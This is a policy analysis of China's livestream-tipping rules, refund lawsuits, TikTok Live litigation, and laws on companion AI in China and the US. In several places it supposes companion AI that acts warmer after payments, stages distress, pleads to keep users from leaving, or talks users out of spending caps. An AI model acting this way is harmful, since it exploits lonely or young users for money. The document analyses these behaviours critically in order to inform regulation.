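Caixin's *China Launches Campaign to Clean Up Livestream Tipping* (2025) describes a campaign with four targets. One was sexual suggestion, including a game called "emperor choosing concubines". Another was false personas. Streamers had pretended to be poor people, royalty, soldiers or doctors, and some had invented misfortunes or used AI-generated content to deceive viewers. The regulator also targeted streamers who befriended minors and taught them to use their parents' identities.

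The last target was platform design. Some platforms had no reasonable cap on single tips or daily spending, promoted streamers according to the tips they received, or gave large tippers privileges such as immunity from being muted or removed from a stream. Caixin notes that authorities had already ordered platforms to remove tipping leaderboards in mid-2022. Platforms had therefore either ignored parts of the earlier rules or found substitutes for what they removed.

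The rule against false personas is hard to apply to companion AI because every companion has an invented life. A user who knows this isn't deceived by a story about a childhood in Paris. An invented misfortune that ends in a request for a gift is closer to what the campaign targeted, even if the user knows the character is software.

### The eleven requirements of April 2026

The regulator's next step was a permanent set of rules. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued notice on regulation and management of online live streaming* dates the notice to April 4, 2026, and lists it as in force. The regulator made it public on April 13. The requirements below follow 新华社's *中央网信办发布新规加强网络直播打赏规范管理* (2026), a summary by the state news agency Xinhua. Platforms must:

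1. Publish clear rules for top-ups, tips, rankings and interactive features, without hiding them behind repeated links or long terms.
2. Make streamers with a record of violations wait until three months after their penalty ends before they can earn tips. A streamer whom the platform mutes also loses tipping income for two to three times as long as the mute.
3. Offer a spending cap to anyone who tips for the first time. Users choose their own maximum per tip and per day, and the platform must check with those who decline a cap or change it.
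4. Switch on spending reminders by default, and check with users who turn them off.
5. Keep users' spending private unless they agree to show it. Platforms may not use tips as the only basis for ranking users, or for ranking or recommending streamers.
6. Review interactive features tied to tips. Platforms may not encourage tipping through cash-back offers or fake tips to themselves, or give tippers special protection.
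7. Apply age limits, and investigate when a minor seems to be using an adult's account.
8. Keep an up-to-date list of forbidden ways to earn tips.
9. Watch for abnormal tipping and confirm it with the user.
10. Improve how they handle complaints. In refund disputes involving minors, the minor's best interests come first, according to Jiang (2026), in *Livestream tipping services to be regulated*.
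11. Punish violations more severely and publicize them.

The cap is weaker in one respect than the 2020 limits, which the platform set and enforced, because users can now choose a very high cap or none at all. A low cap could make a candid companion more profitable than a needy one, but the heavy spenders whose money determines which one earns more are probably the least likely to set a low cap.

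The rule on rankings is also narrow. It applies only when a ranking is based solely on tips, so a platform could keep gift income in its objective as long as it included something else. A leaderboard like YouTube's, which counts chat messages as well as gifts, would probably comply. So would a recommender like Kwai's, whose training rewarded follows and other actions along with gifts.

Keeping spending private by default removes some of the status that a large gift brings, but viewers who want others to see what they spend can agree to show it.

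### Staged distress and paid companionship

In July 2026, the regulator began another two-month campaign, this time against group livestreams, in which several performers appear together. The order, published in full as 中央网信办's *违规PK刺激打赏、内容低俗不良…网信办整治网络娱乐团播乱象* (2026), lists practices much closer to paid intimacy.

A regulatory campaign on livestream tipping targeted the practice of giving high tippers priority by tying the size of their tips to "exclusive interaction" or emotional "deep companionship". It also targeted inventing a quarrel or an emotional breakdown so that viewers would tip to comfort the performer. A companion AI that became warmer after each gift, or seemed upset until one arrived, would be doing much the same thing. However, the campaign applied to livestreams, and its order does not mention companion apps.

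The list also includes persuading viewers to turn off their spending caps and reminders. The regulator had required platforms to offer those protections only three months earlier, so streamers were apparently already talking viewers out of them. A companion AI could do this more easily, since it talks to each user in private and may know which arguments work on them.

In battles between streamers, performers also may not keep shouting that they need just a little more, and platforms may not multiply the points that a tip earns. Agencies may not pose as rich fans to make heavy spending look normal, or force performers to stream through the night.

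The table sorts the main Chinese measures by what they act on.

| Measure | Payment | Display | Streamer's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 notice | Real names, limits, reminders, delayed payout | – | Viewers get tips back if the streamer breaks the law |
| 2022 rules | No top-ups or gifts for minors | No tipping leaderboards | No performers under 16 |
| October 2025 campaign | Missing caps | Rankings based on tips | False personas, sexual suggestion, befriending minors for tips |
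| April 2026 notice | Optional caps, default reminders, age limits, checks on abnormal tipping | Spending private by default, no rankings based on tips alone | Loss of tipping income after violations |
| July 2026 campaign | Persuading viewers to turn off caps | Live display of tip totals | Staged distress, companionship tied to tips |

Rules on payment would be easiest to apply to companion apps, because users buy coins in much the same way as on livestreaming platforms. Rules on how gifts are displayed would have little effect in a private chat, where nobody else can see them. Rules on streamers' conduct would have to apply to the AI persona, so a regulator would need to examine what the persona says to users before and after they pay.

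### How consent fits with the ban on minors

The 2026 notice appears to relax the 2022 ban. Children under 8 still may not tip, but those aged 8 to 15 may do so with a guardian's consent. Minors aged 16 and over need either a guardian's consent or proof of income.

These age bands closely follow China's Civil Code, under which a child under eight cannot make a valid contract. Older minors generally need a guardian's approval for transactions beyond their age and understanding, while 16- and 17-year-olds who live mainly on their own earnings count as adults. The notice therefore brings the platforms' rules closer to the law that courts already use in refund cases.

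Xinhua's summary of the notice does not mention the 2022 ban, and the notice and the ban are hard to reconcile as written. *未成年人被诱导高额打赏怎么办* (刘, 2026), a June report for China Youth Daily, still cited the ban as a rule that minors were evading. Douyin also still disables tipping on accounts registered to minors, according to *为暑期未成年人权益保护织起安全网* (宋, 2026), a commentary published in August. In practice, consent seems to be a minimum requirement, and a platform can still refuse tips from all minors.

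### The 17-year-old who spent 450,000 yuan

A Beijing case that drew wide attention in April 2025 shows how courts divide responsibility. A 17-year-old registered on an entertainment platform under his real name and linked his father's bank card. Over a year, he added more than 450,000 yuan ($65,900) to the account and used the money to tip streamers.

A platform noticed a user's unusual spending and suspended his top-ups and tips. He phoned customer service and pretended to be his father. The platform lifted every restriction because of that call, and he spent much more.

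Jiang reports that the court held the large tips invalid because the boy had limited legal capacity, his parents had not consented beforehand, and they refused to approve the spending afterwards. The court found that the platform had failed in its duty to review and supervise, but it also blamed the boy for impersonating his father and the parents for poor oversight. The platform had to return 240,000 yuan, about 53% of the money.

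The platform's system worked, but the platform then made the mistake of accepting weak evidence. The check on abnormal tipping that the 2026 notice requires would achieve little if a phone call were enough to pass it.

The refund may not be a strong deterrent either. Platforms usually keep half of a tip, according to 新华社's *千笔楼丨“豪掷千金”的违规打赏，为何屡禁不止？* (2026), a Xinhua article on why improper tipping persists. At that rate, this platform would have kept about 225,000 yuan, slightly less than it had to return. If every such case involved the same sums and the platform paid the whole refund itself, it would lose money overall only if at least about 94% of families recovered their money. This estimate leaves out legal costs, fines and damage to the platform's reputation, but many families never sue. Lawyers told Xinhua that people often give up because evidence is hard to preserve and cases take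 so much time and effort.

Adults can recover money too. In one case Xinhua describes, a married man gave a streamer more than 3.4 million yuan (about $500,000) in a single month while they were meeting offline, supposedly as a couple. The court found that she had deliberately induced him to tip and that the platform had failed to supervise her. It ordered the platform to return 7.875 million yuan (about $1.15 million). In another case, a retired man switched from gifts to direct transfers, and the court ordered the streamer to repay 144,000 yuan plus interest.

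The first of these cases matters more for companion AI, because the court held a platform responsible when a streamer used romance to earn tips. A companion AI company would find it harder to blame someone else, since it controls both the romantic character and the payment system.

### How streamers and minors get around the rules

Judges at the Beijing Internet Court described several methods of evasion to Liu. On one platform that appears often in their cases, people can register with a phone number and tip up to about 2,000 yuan ($290) before they must provide identification and a face scan.

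Judge Mao Chunlian said that some streamers who know a viewer is a minor find an adult to pass this check for the viewer. The minor can then keep tipping, and the false registration makes a refund harder to get. When the verified owner of the account is a stranger to the family, the platform usually denies that a child spent the money.

Streamers also move the conversation to private messages. Judge Yan Jun described a junior high school girl who gave nearly 1 million yuan to a male streamer because she considered herself his good friend and thought she should support him. He had taught her code words to hide her age. When she had an exam, she wrote in the stream that she was going "driving", and the platform later cited the message as evidence that she was an adult.

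In other cases, "going to work" meant sending tips and "taking an exam" meant helping a streamer win a battle. One minor went through nine accounts because the platform kept restricting or banning them.

Simulated romance also appears in these cases. After a 13-year-old boy tipped a female streamer almost 10,000 yuan, she contacted him. He pretended to be an adult, and they began what he believed was an online relationship on WeChat. Over three months he gave her more than 460,000 yuan that his family needed for his father's medical treatment. The platform and the streamer returned most of it in a settlement.

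Mao said that most streamers contact viewers who seem likely to tip rather than seeking out minors, but they keep cultivating anyone who spends heavily, including children. A companion trained on the value of gifts could behave similarly, because it would learn to respond to signs of spending and have no reason to consider the user's age.

A streamer has to message viewers outside the platform to avoid its monitoring, but a companion AI's conversations stay inside the company's app. The company could search all of them for requests for money, and a regulator could demand the records. Manipulation would therefore be easier to prove than in the Beijing cases, where families often cannot show that the person who messaged their child was the streamer.

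### Whether the rules have worked

No published study appears to compare spending before and after any of these rules. Caixin's *China's Livestream Platforms Ordered to Stop Minors Tipping* (2022) warned that the ban could threaten a promising source of revenue. But a fall in platforms' income would be hard to attribute to that ban, because regulators were also removing leaderboards, and in 2023 bans on several high-profile streamers led some platforms to scale back livestreaming.

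The industry remained large, with 833 million users in China in December 2024. Streamers' behavior on air also seems to have changed little. After the 2026 notice, a Xinhua reporter watched a battle in which gifts costing 1,799 and 2,888 yuan appeared one after another, and the top spender passed 10,000 yuan (about $1,460) within minutes. The rules had therefore not ended contests in which people spend large sums quickly. However, this was a single stream, and it doesn't prove a violation because the notice allows battles and expensive gifts.

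The repeated official campaigns are better evidence of poor compliance. The broadcasting regulator told platforms to limit users' spending in 2020, and the internet regulator was still criticizing platforms for not having caps in 2025. But a regulator that looks harder will find more violations, so repeated campaigns do not show that the problem is growing.

Refund figures would be just as hard to interpret. Douyin says it refunds verified spending by minors in full, within 24 hours on average. Easier refunds would lead more families to apply even if fewer children were tipping. Criminal groups also pose as minors to claim refunds, and children's spending looks like adult spending when parents share their accounts with them.

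A platform could get a clearer answer by giving a randomly chosen half of its new users a low default spending cap, then comparing what the two groups spend over several months. It would also need to count spending through users' other accounts, or the cap could appear to work when users were evading it.

### The lawsuits over TikTok Live

American cases have focused on what TikTok knew and what it told the public. Utah's Division of Consumer Protection sued the company over TikTok Live in June 2024. In a statement, the Utah Attorney General alleges that adults can send TikTok currency to young users in exchange for sexual exploitation, and that TikTok takes a cut of each payment. Utah also accuses TikTok of using dark patterns to get people to make purchases, according to *Utah AG Alleges TikTok LIVE Facilitates Payments for Illegal Activity*, a summary by the law firm Cozen O'Connor.

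A judge later ordered the release of most of the passages blacked out in the public version. The fuller complaint, in the Utah Attorney General's *Notice of Filing Less Redacted Complaint with Exhibit A* (2025), quotes TikTok as admitting that "we've created an environment that encourages sexual content." It also alleges that TikTok hides from viewers that streamers receive only half of the money spent on gifts.

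Court records describe hundreds of thousands of children getting past TikTok Live's age limit, according to Utah News Dispatch's *New court records claim TikTok knew its LIVE feature was used* (2025). The Utah Department of Commerce's *TikTok Live Unsealed Redaction Highlights* (2025) adds that TikTok did not verify users' identities before 2022, and then began with only those it considered high-risk. In 2023, TikTok's compliance staff reported "major money laundering criminal patterns" on Live.

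These are still allegations, although some rest on TikTok's internal records. KSL's *Lawsuit alleging TikTok allows for the sexual exploitation of minors can advance* reports that TikTok asked the court to dismiss the case, citing jurisdiction and federal legal protections. Judge Coral Sanchez refused, and the Utah Department of Commerce called the ruling a significant legal victory in *Utah Court Denies TikTok’s Motion to Dismiss in the State’s Second Lawsuit*.

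By late September 2026, Utah's case had not gone to trial, and Alabama was preparing for the first US trial against TikTok. Alabama accuses the company of making the app addictive to young users and misleading consumers about its safety (Novak Jones, 2026, *First US trial against TikTok to test claims*).

More internal warnings came out the following month. *TikTok staff raised child safety alarms* (McQue, 2026) reports on court records in which employees warned about minors appearing in sexual content that viewers could pay to access. One executive described months of arguing with "people who didn't think the harms are severe enough." If the records are accurate, some staff recognized the problem but could not get the company to fix a feature that earned it money.

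The DC Attorney General (2024) makes a different argument, that Live operates as an unlicensed money transmission system. This conflicts with TikTok's policy that sending a gift transfers nothing of value to another user. If a court treated gifts as transfers of money, TikTok could face the licensing rules that apply to payment companies. The argument would probably not work against most companion apps, because the company keeps the payment instead of passing it to a performer.

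### Guidance on in-app currency

European consumer authorities have focused more on the virtual currency used to buy gifts than on the gifts themselves. In March 2025, the European Union's network of national consumer authorities published principles for virtual currency in games. Under these principles, companies should show what an item costs in real money, avoid making people buy more currency than they need, and respect buyers' right to cancel a purchase of unused currency within 14 days. The principles are not themselves binding, but they interpret existing consumer law.

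YouTube sells Jewels in bundles, which can conflict with the second principle because a viewer may have to buy more Jewels than a gift requires. The store listing for Feel Apps' *AI Chat Girlfriend* has a more basic problem, since it doesn't say what a coin buys.

Clear prices would help users who do not realize how much they are spending. In one of the Beijing Internet Court's cases, an eight-year-old boy spent 170,000 yuan (about $25,000) in one night after a streamer promised a sports car in return for a virtual rocket. He told the judge he thought he was sending symbols such as little stars and didn't know the gifts cost money. But a price label alone would probably not have stopped the girl who gave nearly 1 million yuan to a streamer she saw as a friend, since she had borrowed on a credit card to keep tipping.

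## How rules for companion AI treat paid attachment

Rules for companion AI mostly restrict how a character may behave and do little to limit what adults spend. China's rules, the broadest so far, ban emotional manipulation and protect users who want to leave, but they don't cap adult spending or forbid companies from training companions on gift income. US state laws focus on suicide, disclosure and minors.

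### What China's Measures cover

On April 10, 2026, five Chinese agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Administration of AI Anthropomorphic Interaction Services, which took effect on July 15. The Measures apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating and offer the Chinese public continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service bots, work assistants and study tools that do not offer such interaction. The law firm City-Yuwa (2026) published a full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*.

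One of the two bans in Article 8 most relevant to gifts is on excessively catering to users, inducing emotional dependence or addiction, and damaging their real relationships. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the damage as part of the offense, while Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line Between Tools and Relationships* treats it as an alternative to dependence. The Chinese wording, which Xinhua's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026) reproduces, seems closer to the first reading. If that reading is correct, the ban would protect isolated people least, because they have few relationships for a companion to damage.

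The other ban is on using emotional manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) interprets this as covering improper pressure to spend. A companion that acted heartbroken until its user bought a $500 gift would probably violate the ban. A companion that asked for $2 every night would be harder to challenge, because no single payment looks unreasonable even though the gifts would add up to $730 a year.

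Article 10 comes closest to regulating a companion's objective, because it prohibits companies from making it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. But a system can learn to increase dependence without anyone choosing that goal. A company that trained its companion to earn gifts could truthfully say its goal was revenue, and the article does not specify whether regulators should judge the company's intention or the system's learned behavior.

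Several other articles affect income less directly:

- **Article 13** requires a company to step in when it finds that a user is facing or has suffered a major financial loss. It must offer help and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. This applies to adults too, but the article does not define a major loss or mention gifts.
- **Article 14** bans virtual partners and relatives for minors. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for other companion services, and parents must be able to limit top-ups and block particular characters.
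- **Article 16** requires separate consent before a company trains a model on sensitive personal information from a user's chats.
- **Article 19** requires an easy way to leave. When a user asks to leave, for example by typing a keyword, the company must stop the service promptly and may not keep the conversation going to prevent it.

Article 19 would probably rule out many of the farewells that De Freitas and his colleagues recorded, including the effective "one more thing" line, but it would not stop a character from asking for a gift before the farewell.

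None of the 32 articles limits how much an adult may spend. Regulators also may not learn which apps depend on heavy spenders. Companies must submit a safety assessment when they launch a companion service, and again when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Article 23 requires the assessment to cover topics including the number of users, their ages and how long they use the service. It does not list spending, although regulators can ask for other information.

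### Fines smaller than one person's gifts

The largest fine under the Measures is 200,000 yuan (about $29,000), and it applies only when a violation endangers someone's life or health and has harmful consequences. For other serious violations, or if a company refuses to correct a problem, the maximum is 100,000 yuan. A company that manipulated users into overspending would normally be fined no more than 100,000 yuan.

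The Beijing teenager who tipped streamers 450,000 yuan in a year spent more than twice the highest fine. A companion company that received the same amount would have no streamer to pay, so it could keep most of the money even after paying the fine. Talkie and Xingye together took in about $28,000 a day from subscriptions and top-ups in the first nine months of 2025, so the maximum fine would equal roughly one day of those payments. (Only Xingye operates in China.)

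Regulators can go further than fines by suspending new registrations or ordering a company to stop the service. Closure would cost a large app far more than a 200,000 yuan fine. App stores must also check that companion apps have completed the required assessments.

The fines in the Measures apply only where no other law sets a penalty. China's Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual revenue for serious violations, so a company could be fined much more for training on sensitive chats without consent than for pressuring users to buy gifts.

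### Closures and grief

Companies responded to the Measures before regulators had fined anyone under them. Tencent closed custom personas in its assistant Yuanbao on June 30, Just Security reports, and ByteDance and Alibaba did the same in Doubao and Qwen around July 15. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March 2026 and Qwen about 166 million, though many may never have used a persona.

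Users had about ten days' notice. Some had modeled their companions on dead relatives or partners. ABC News' *Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026) describes Li Linlin, a 24-year-old who had exchanged about 700,000 words with an AI boyfriend over two years. She cried for days and never said goodbye. Other users uninstalled the apps in protest, urged people to call the authorities, or uploaded their chat histories to other apps to try to recreate their companions. Some parents were relieved because their young children had been using companions heavily.

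The closures affected general assistants most visibly, while smaller companion apps kept running. ByteDance sent Doubao users to Maoxiang, its app for chatting with AI characters. ByteDance still has an incentive to profit from users' attachment there, and that incentive may be stronger because a companion app has little else to sell.

Protection for minors on Maoxiang also looks uneven. Its minor mode offers just four characters, all teachers or tutors, but its July privacy policy says only that the app "may" require age verification. Children can register with an adult's phone number or identity number.

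Critics argue that the rules remove a source of comfort without replacing it. In *China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void*, Zhang (2026) argues that policymakers should support people who seek comfort from AI. She describes one woman who felt that only her AI companion listened, because other people called her melodramatic. Song Wenxin, a 22-year-old designer, told the Associated Press that AI had helped her when she moved to Chengdu for her first job and knew nobody her own age.

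Trials showing that companions temporarily reduce loneliness support this criticism, but they don't show that people need a companion that asks for money or discourages them from closing it. A rule could restrict those practices and leave the rest of the service in place. The large platforms may have shut down their personas because the Measures don't clearly separate acceptable warmth from induced dependence, and shutting everything down was the safest way to comply.

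In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Chinese legal scholars Dong and Wang (2026) argue that the Measures' definitions need work and that their test for vulnerability is too simple. They would take a user's mental state into account. This could extend protection to a lonely 35-year-old who spends heavily, but the company would have to assess users' mental health and could use that information to find people who are easy to pressure.

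Chen Liang, who heads an AI law school in Chongqing, is more optimistic. He told Xinhua that the Measures would push companies away from maximizing immersion and loyalty and toward healthier products with clear limits. That shift will depend on whether healthier products can cover their costs.

### Draft rules for virtual streamers

China's internet regulator has also proposed rules for "digital virtual humans". It published a draft on April 3, 2026, and took comments until May 6. CTILS's *Analysis of China’s Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) explains that the draft covers simulated human figures whether a person or a computer controls them. The rules could therefore apply to both VTubers with human performers and AI characters like Neuro-sama, if they streamed in China.

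The draft deals with spending in general terms. It would ban offering minors virtual intimate relationships or services that induce excessive spending, according to China National Radio's *网信办拟出台新规 全流程规范数字虚拟人服务* (2026). Huang's *数字虚拟人新规解读和对零售行业的主要影响及合规建议*, a lawyer's guide for retailers, also describes a ban on maliciously inducing people to spend, which is not limited to minors. The guide discusses livestreams at length but identifies no rule specific to tips.

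An AI streamer that invented a crisis to collect gifts could violate the ban on malicious inducement. China's livestream tipping rules would probably apply too, because they bind the platform regardless of who or what performs. The companion Measures would more clearly cover a private companion with an animated body than an AI streamer.

The rules were still a draft in August 2026, when Chen (2026) called in *构建良性治理生态，促进数字虚拟人技术发展应用* for regulators to put them into effect soon. Chen, a law professor at Nankai University, warned that emotionally interactive virtual humans could lead minors into dependence or irrational spending. The draft's maximum fine is 200,000 yuan, the same as in the companion Measures.

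### State laws in the US

California's SB 243 and New York's S3008C, both in force, are mainly about preventing suicide and making sure people know they are talking to software. California requires companion companies to disclose that the companion is software whenever a reasonable person might be misled, and to have procedures for preventing content about suicide or self-harm. Every three hours, companies must remind users they know to be minors to take a break, and they must protect these users from sexually explicit material. New York requires companies to detect suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and remind users that the companion is not a person.

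An early version of SB 243 would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, a method slot machines use to keep people playing. Legislators removed that restriction before they passed the bill, so SB 243 does not prevent a companion from giving affection unpredictably or an app from selling random card draws.

Users can sue companies under SB 243 without waiting for a regulator (Mills, 2026, *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*). But the lawsuit has to concern one of the duties in the law, and none of those duties requires companies to keep affection separate from payment.

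Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225, which take effect on January 1, 2027, restrict some manipulative tactics used on minors, including reward loops and messages in which a companion acts abandoned. Just Security notes that adults in the US have no equivalent of China's general ban on inducing dependence. California may go further with SB 300, which an Assembly committee approved in August 2026. Mills describes the bill as including measures against manipulative engagement and emotional dependence.

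Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, attributes the difference between American and Chinese rules to their views of users. American laws treat AI as a neutral tool and let adults decide what relationship they want with it, intervening only in extreme cases such as suicide. China's approach assumes that users are vulnerable in these relationships and regulates the design. The American approach has the advantage of leaving adults alone if they are content to give gifts, but a company can adjust the companion to influence that choice.

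Courts may fill part of this gap. 段 and colleagues report that in a Florida case against Character.AI, a federal court let claims about the app's design proceed under product liability law, and did not accept at that stage that a language model's output is automatically protected speech. Families later settled five lawsuits over deaths. This route would probably be harder for someone who had only lost money, because product liability mainly covers injury and property damage.

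### The complaint and fine against Replika

The Replika complaint deals more directly with selling closeness. In January 2025, three organizations filed a complaint against Replika's developer, Luka, with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. They alleged that Luka used fake testimonials, exploited users' vulnerabilities and manipulated people into buying upgrades. According to Mills, the complaint treats Replika's upgrade prompts and paid features as evidence of manipulative design, not just aggressive pricing.

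The FTC has not ruled on these allegations by outside groups. In September 2025, the agency ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they assess the safety of chatbots that act as companions. Nearly a year later, that inquiry had produced no rule, settlement or enforcement action.

In 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka €5 million ($5.6 million), about 190 times the maximum fine under China's companion Measures. The authority objected to Luka's weak age verification, its insufficient legal basis for processing users' data and its lack of transparency about how it used those data.

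The Italian case shows that data protection law can lead to much larger penalties than a law written for companion AI. But the fine did not address charging users for affection. A company could verify ages, explain its data processing and obtain valid consent, and still sell a character that becomes warmer after each purchase.

### Limits on payments and limits on conduct

China's livestream rules at first mainly regulated payments, while its companion rules focus on the character's conduct. The July 2026 livestream campaign narrowed this difference by also targeting staged distress.

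| | Livestream tipping in China | Companion AI in China |
|---|---|---|
| Adults' spending | Platforms must offer caps and turn on reminders | No cap, but the company must step in over a major financial loss |
| Minors' spending | Age limits and guardian's consent | Parents can limit top-ups |
| Paid closeness | Campaign against tying companionship to tips | No virtual partners or relatives for minors, but no specific rule for adults |
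| Manipulation | Campaign against staged distress | No emotional manipulation into harmful decisions |
| Data | No ranking or recommending streamers by tips alone | Separate consent to train on sensitive chat data |

Payment limits are easier to enforce than conduct rules. A regulator can check an app's records to see whether someone exceeded a spending cap, but has to read conversations and judge motives to decide whether a companion manipulated its user. But conduct rules can protect people whom a cap would miss, such as someone who spends little but stays up all night because the character pleads with them.

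Conduct rules also leave the company's incentive in place. If needy behavior earns more, the company has a reason to look for a version the rules do not forbid. A low enough cap removes much of the reward for finding one.

### Possible remedies and what they would cost

**A spending cap** would work only if set close to what heavy spenders would give a character that did not pressure them. In the earlier invented example, a monthly cap of $100 per user made candid persona A more profitable than needy persona B without reducing A's income.

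If the regulator set the cap at $50 instead, A would still earn more than B, but its income would fall from $1,450 to $950. The company might then have to limit free use, leaving people who could not pay with less access. The regulator would also have to estimate what people would spend without pressure, which nobody has measured for companion AI. Users could get around the cap by opening second accounts or paying for several apps, so enforcing it would require identity checks. Many people would not want those on an app that holds their most private conversations.

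**A flat fee** removes the extra income from heavy spenders more completely. But B can still earn more than A if its pleading stops subscribers from canceling. A flat fee therefore needs a rule like China's Article 19, extended to cover canceling a subscription as well as ending a conversation.

To match what A earns from gifts, all 100 of its subscribers would have to stay and pay a higher price of $14.50 each. People who now use the app for free would have to pay or leave. The company would also have a reason to limit long conversations, which cost it more to run. Regulators would need to watch for expensive tiers too, because a $300 "soulmate" subscription would make the company depend on heavy spenders again.

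A rule requiring the character to be equally warm before and after a payment would address paid intimacy directly. The app could confirm each purchase with a standard receipt outside the chat and not tell the model that the user had paid. Auditors could check compliance by comparing replies to accounts with different spending histories.

The rule would have to cover relationship levels as well as individual replies, or a company could make its character cold at first and sell upgrades to ordinary friendliness. The rule would probably reduce gift sales a great deal, since Replika's delighted reactions to purchases are part of what the buyer gets. Some users would also lose a harmless pleasure. A compromise would allow the character one short thank-you that did not depend on the price. The rule would not replace a ban on manipulation, because a companion could still beg every user equally for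 gifts.

Keeping spending data out of training would stop a model from learning directly which replies bring in gifts. A company would have to remove payments from the reward, the data used to train its reward models, and the process that selects training examples. It would also have to leave revenue out of its A/B tests.

China's Article 16 requires consent to train on sensitive information from chats, but a record that someone bought a virtual rose may not count as sensitive. Consent also does not remove the incentive to train for revenue, since people could agree without realizing that the training might make the companion better at getting money from them.

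A company that gave up spending data would lose a useful signal of what people value. If it used conversation length instead, its companion might still plead with users, as auditors found in apps that earn little from gifts. It could ask users whether they were glad they had spent time with the companion, but surveys cost more and fewer people answer them. Outsiders would also struggle to verify compliance without access to the company's training records and test results.

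A less drastic option is to limit how much each person's spending counts when the company trains or compares companions. If the company counted no more than $100 per user, it would choose A, while users could still spend as much as they liked. But it would earn $900 a month less than it would with B. Few companies would accept that voluntarily for long, and a regulator would find this limit much harder to check than a cap on the payments themselves.
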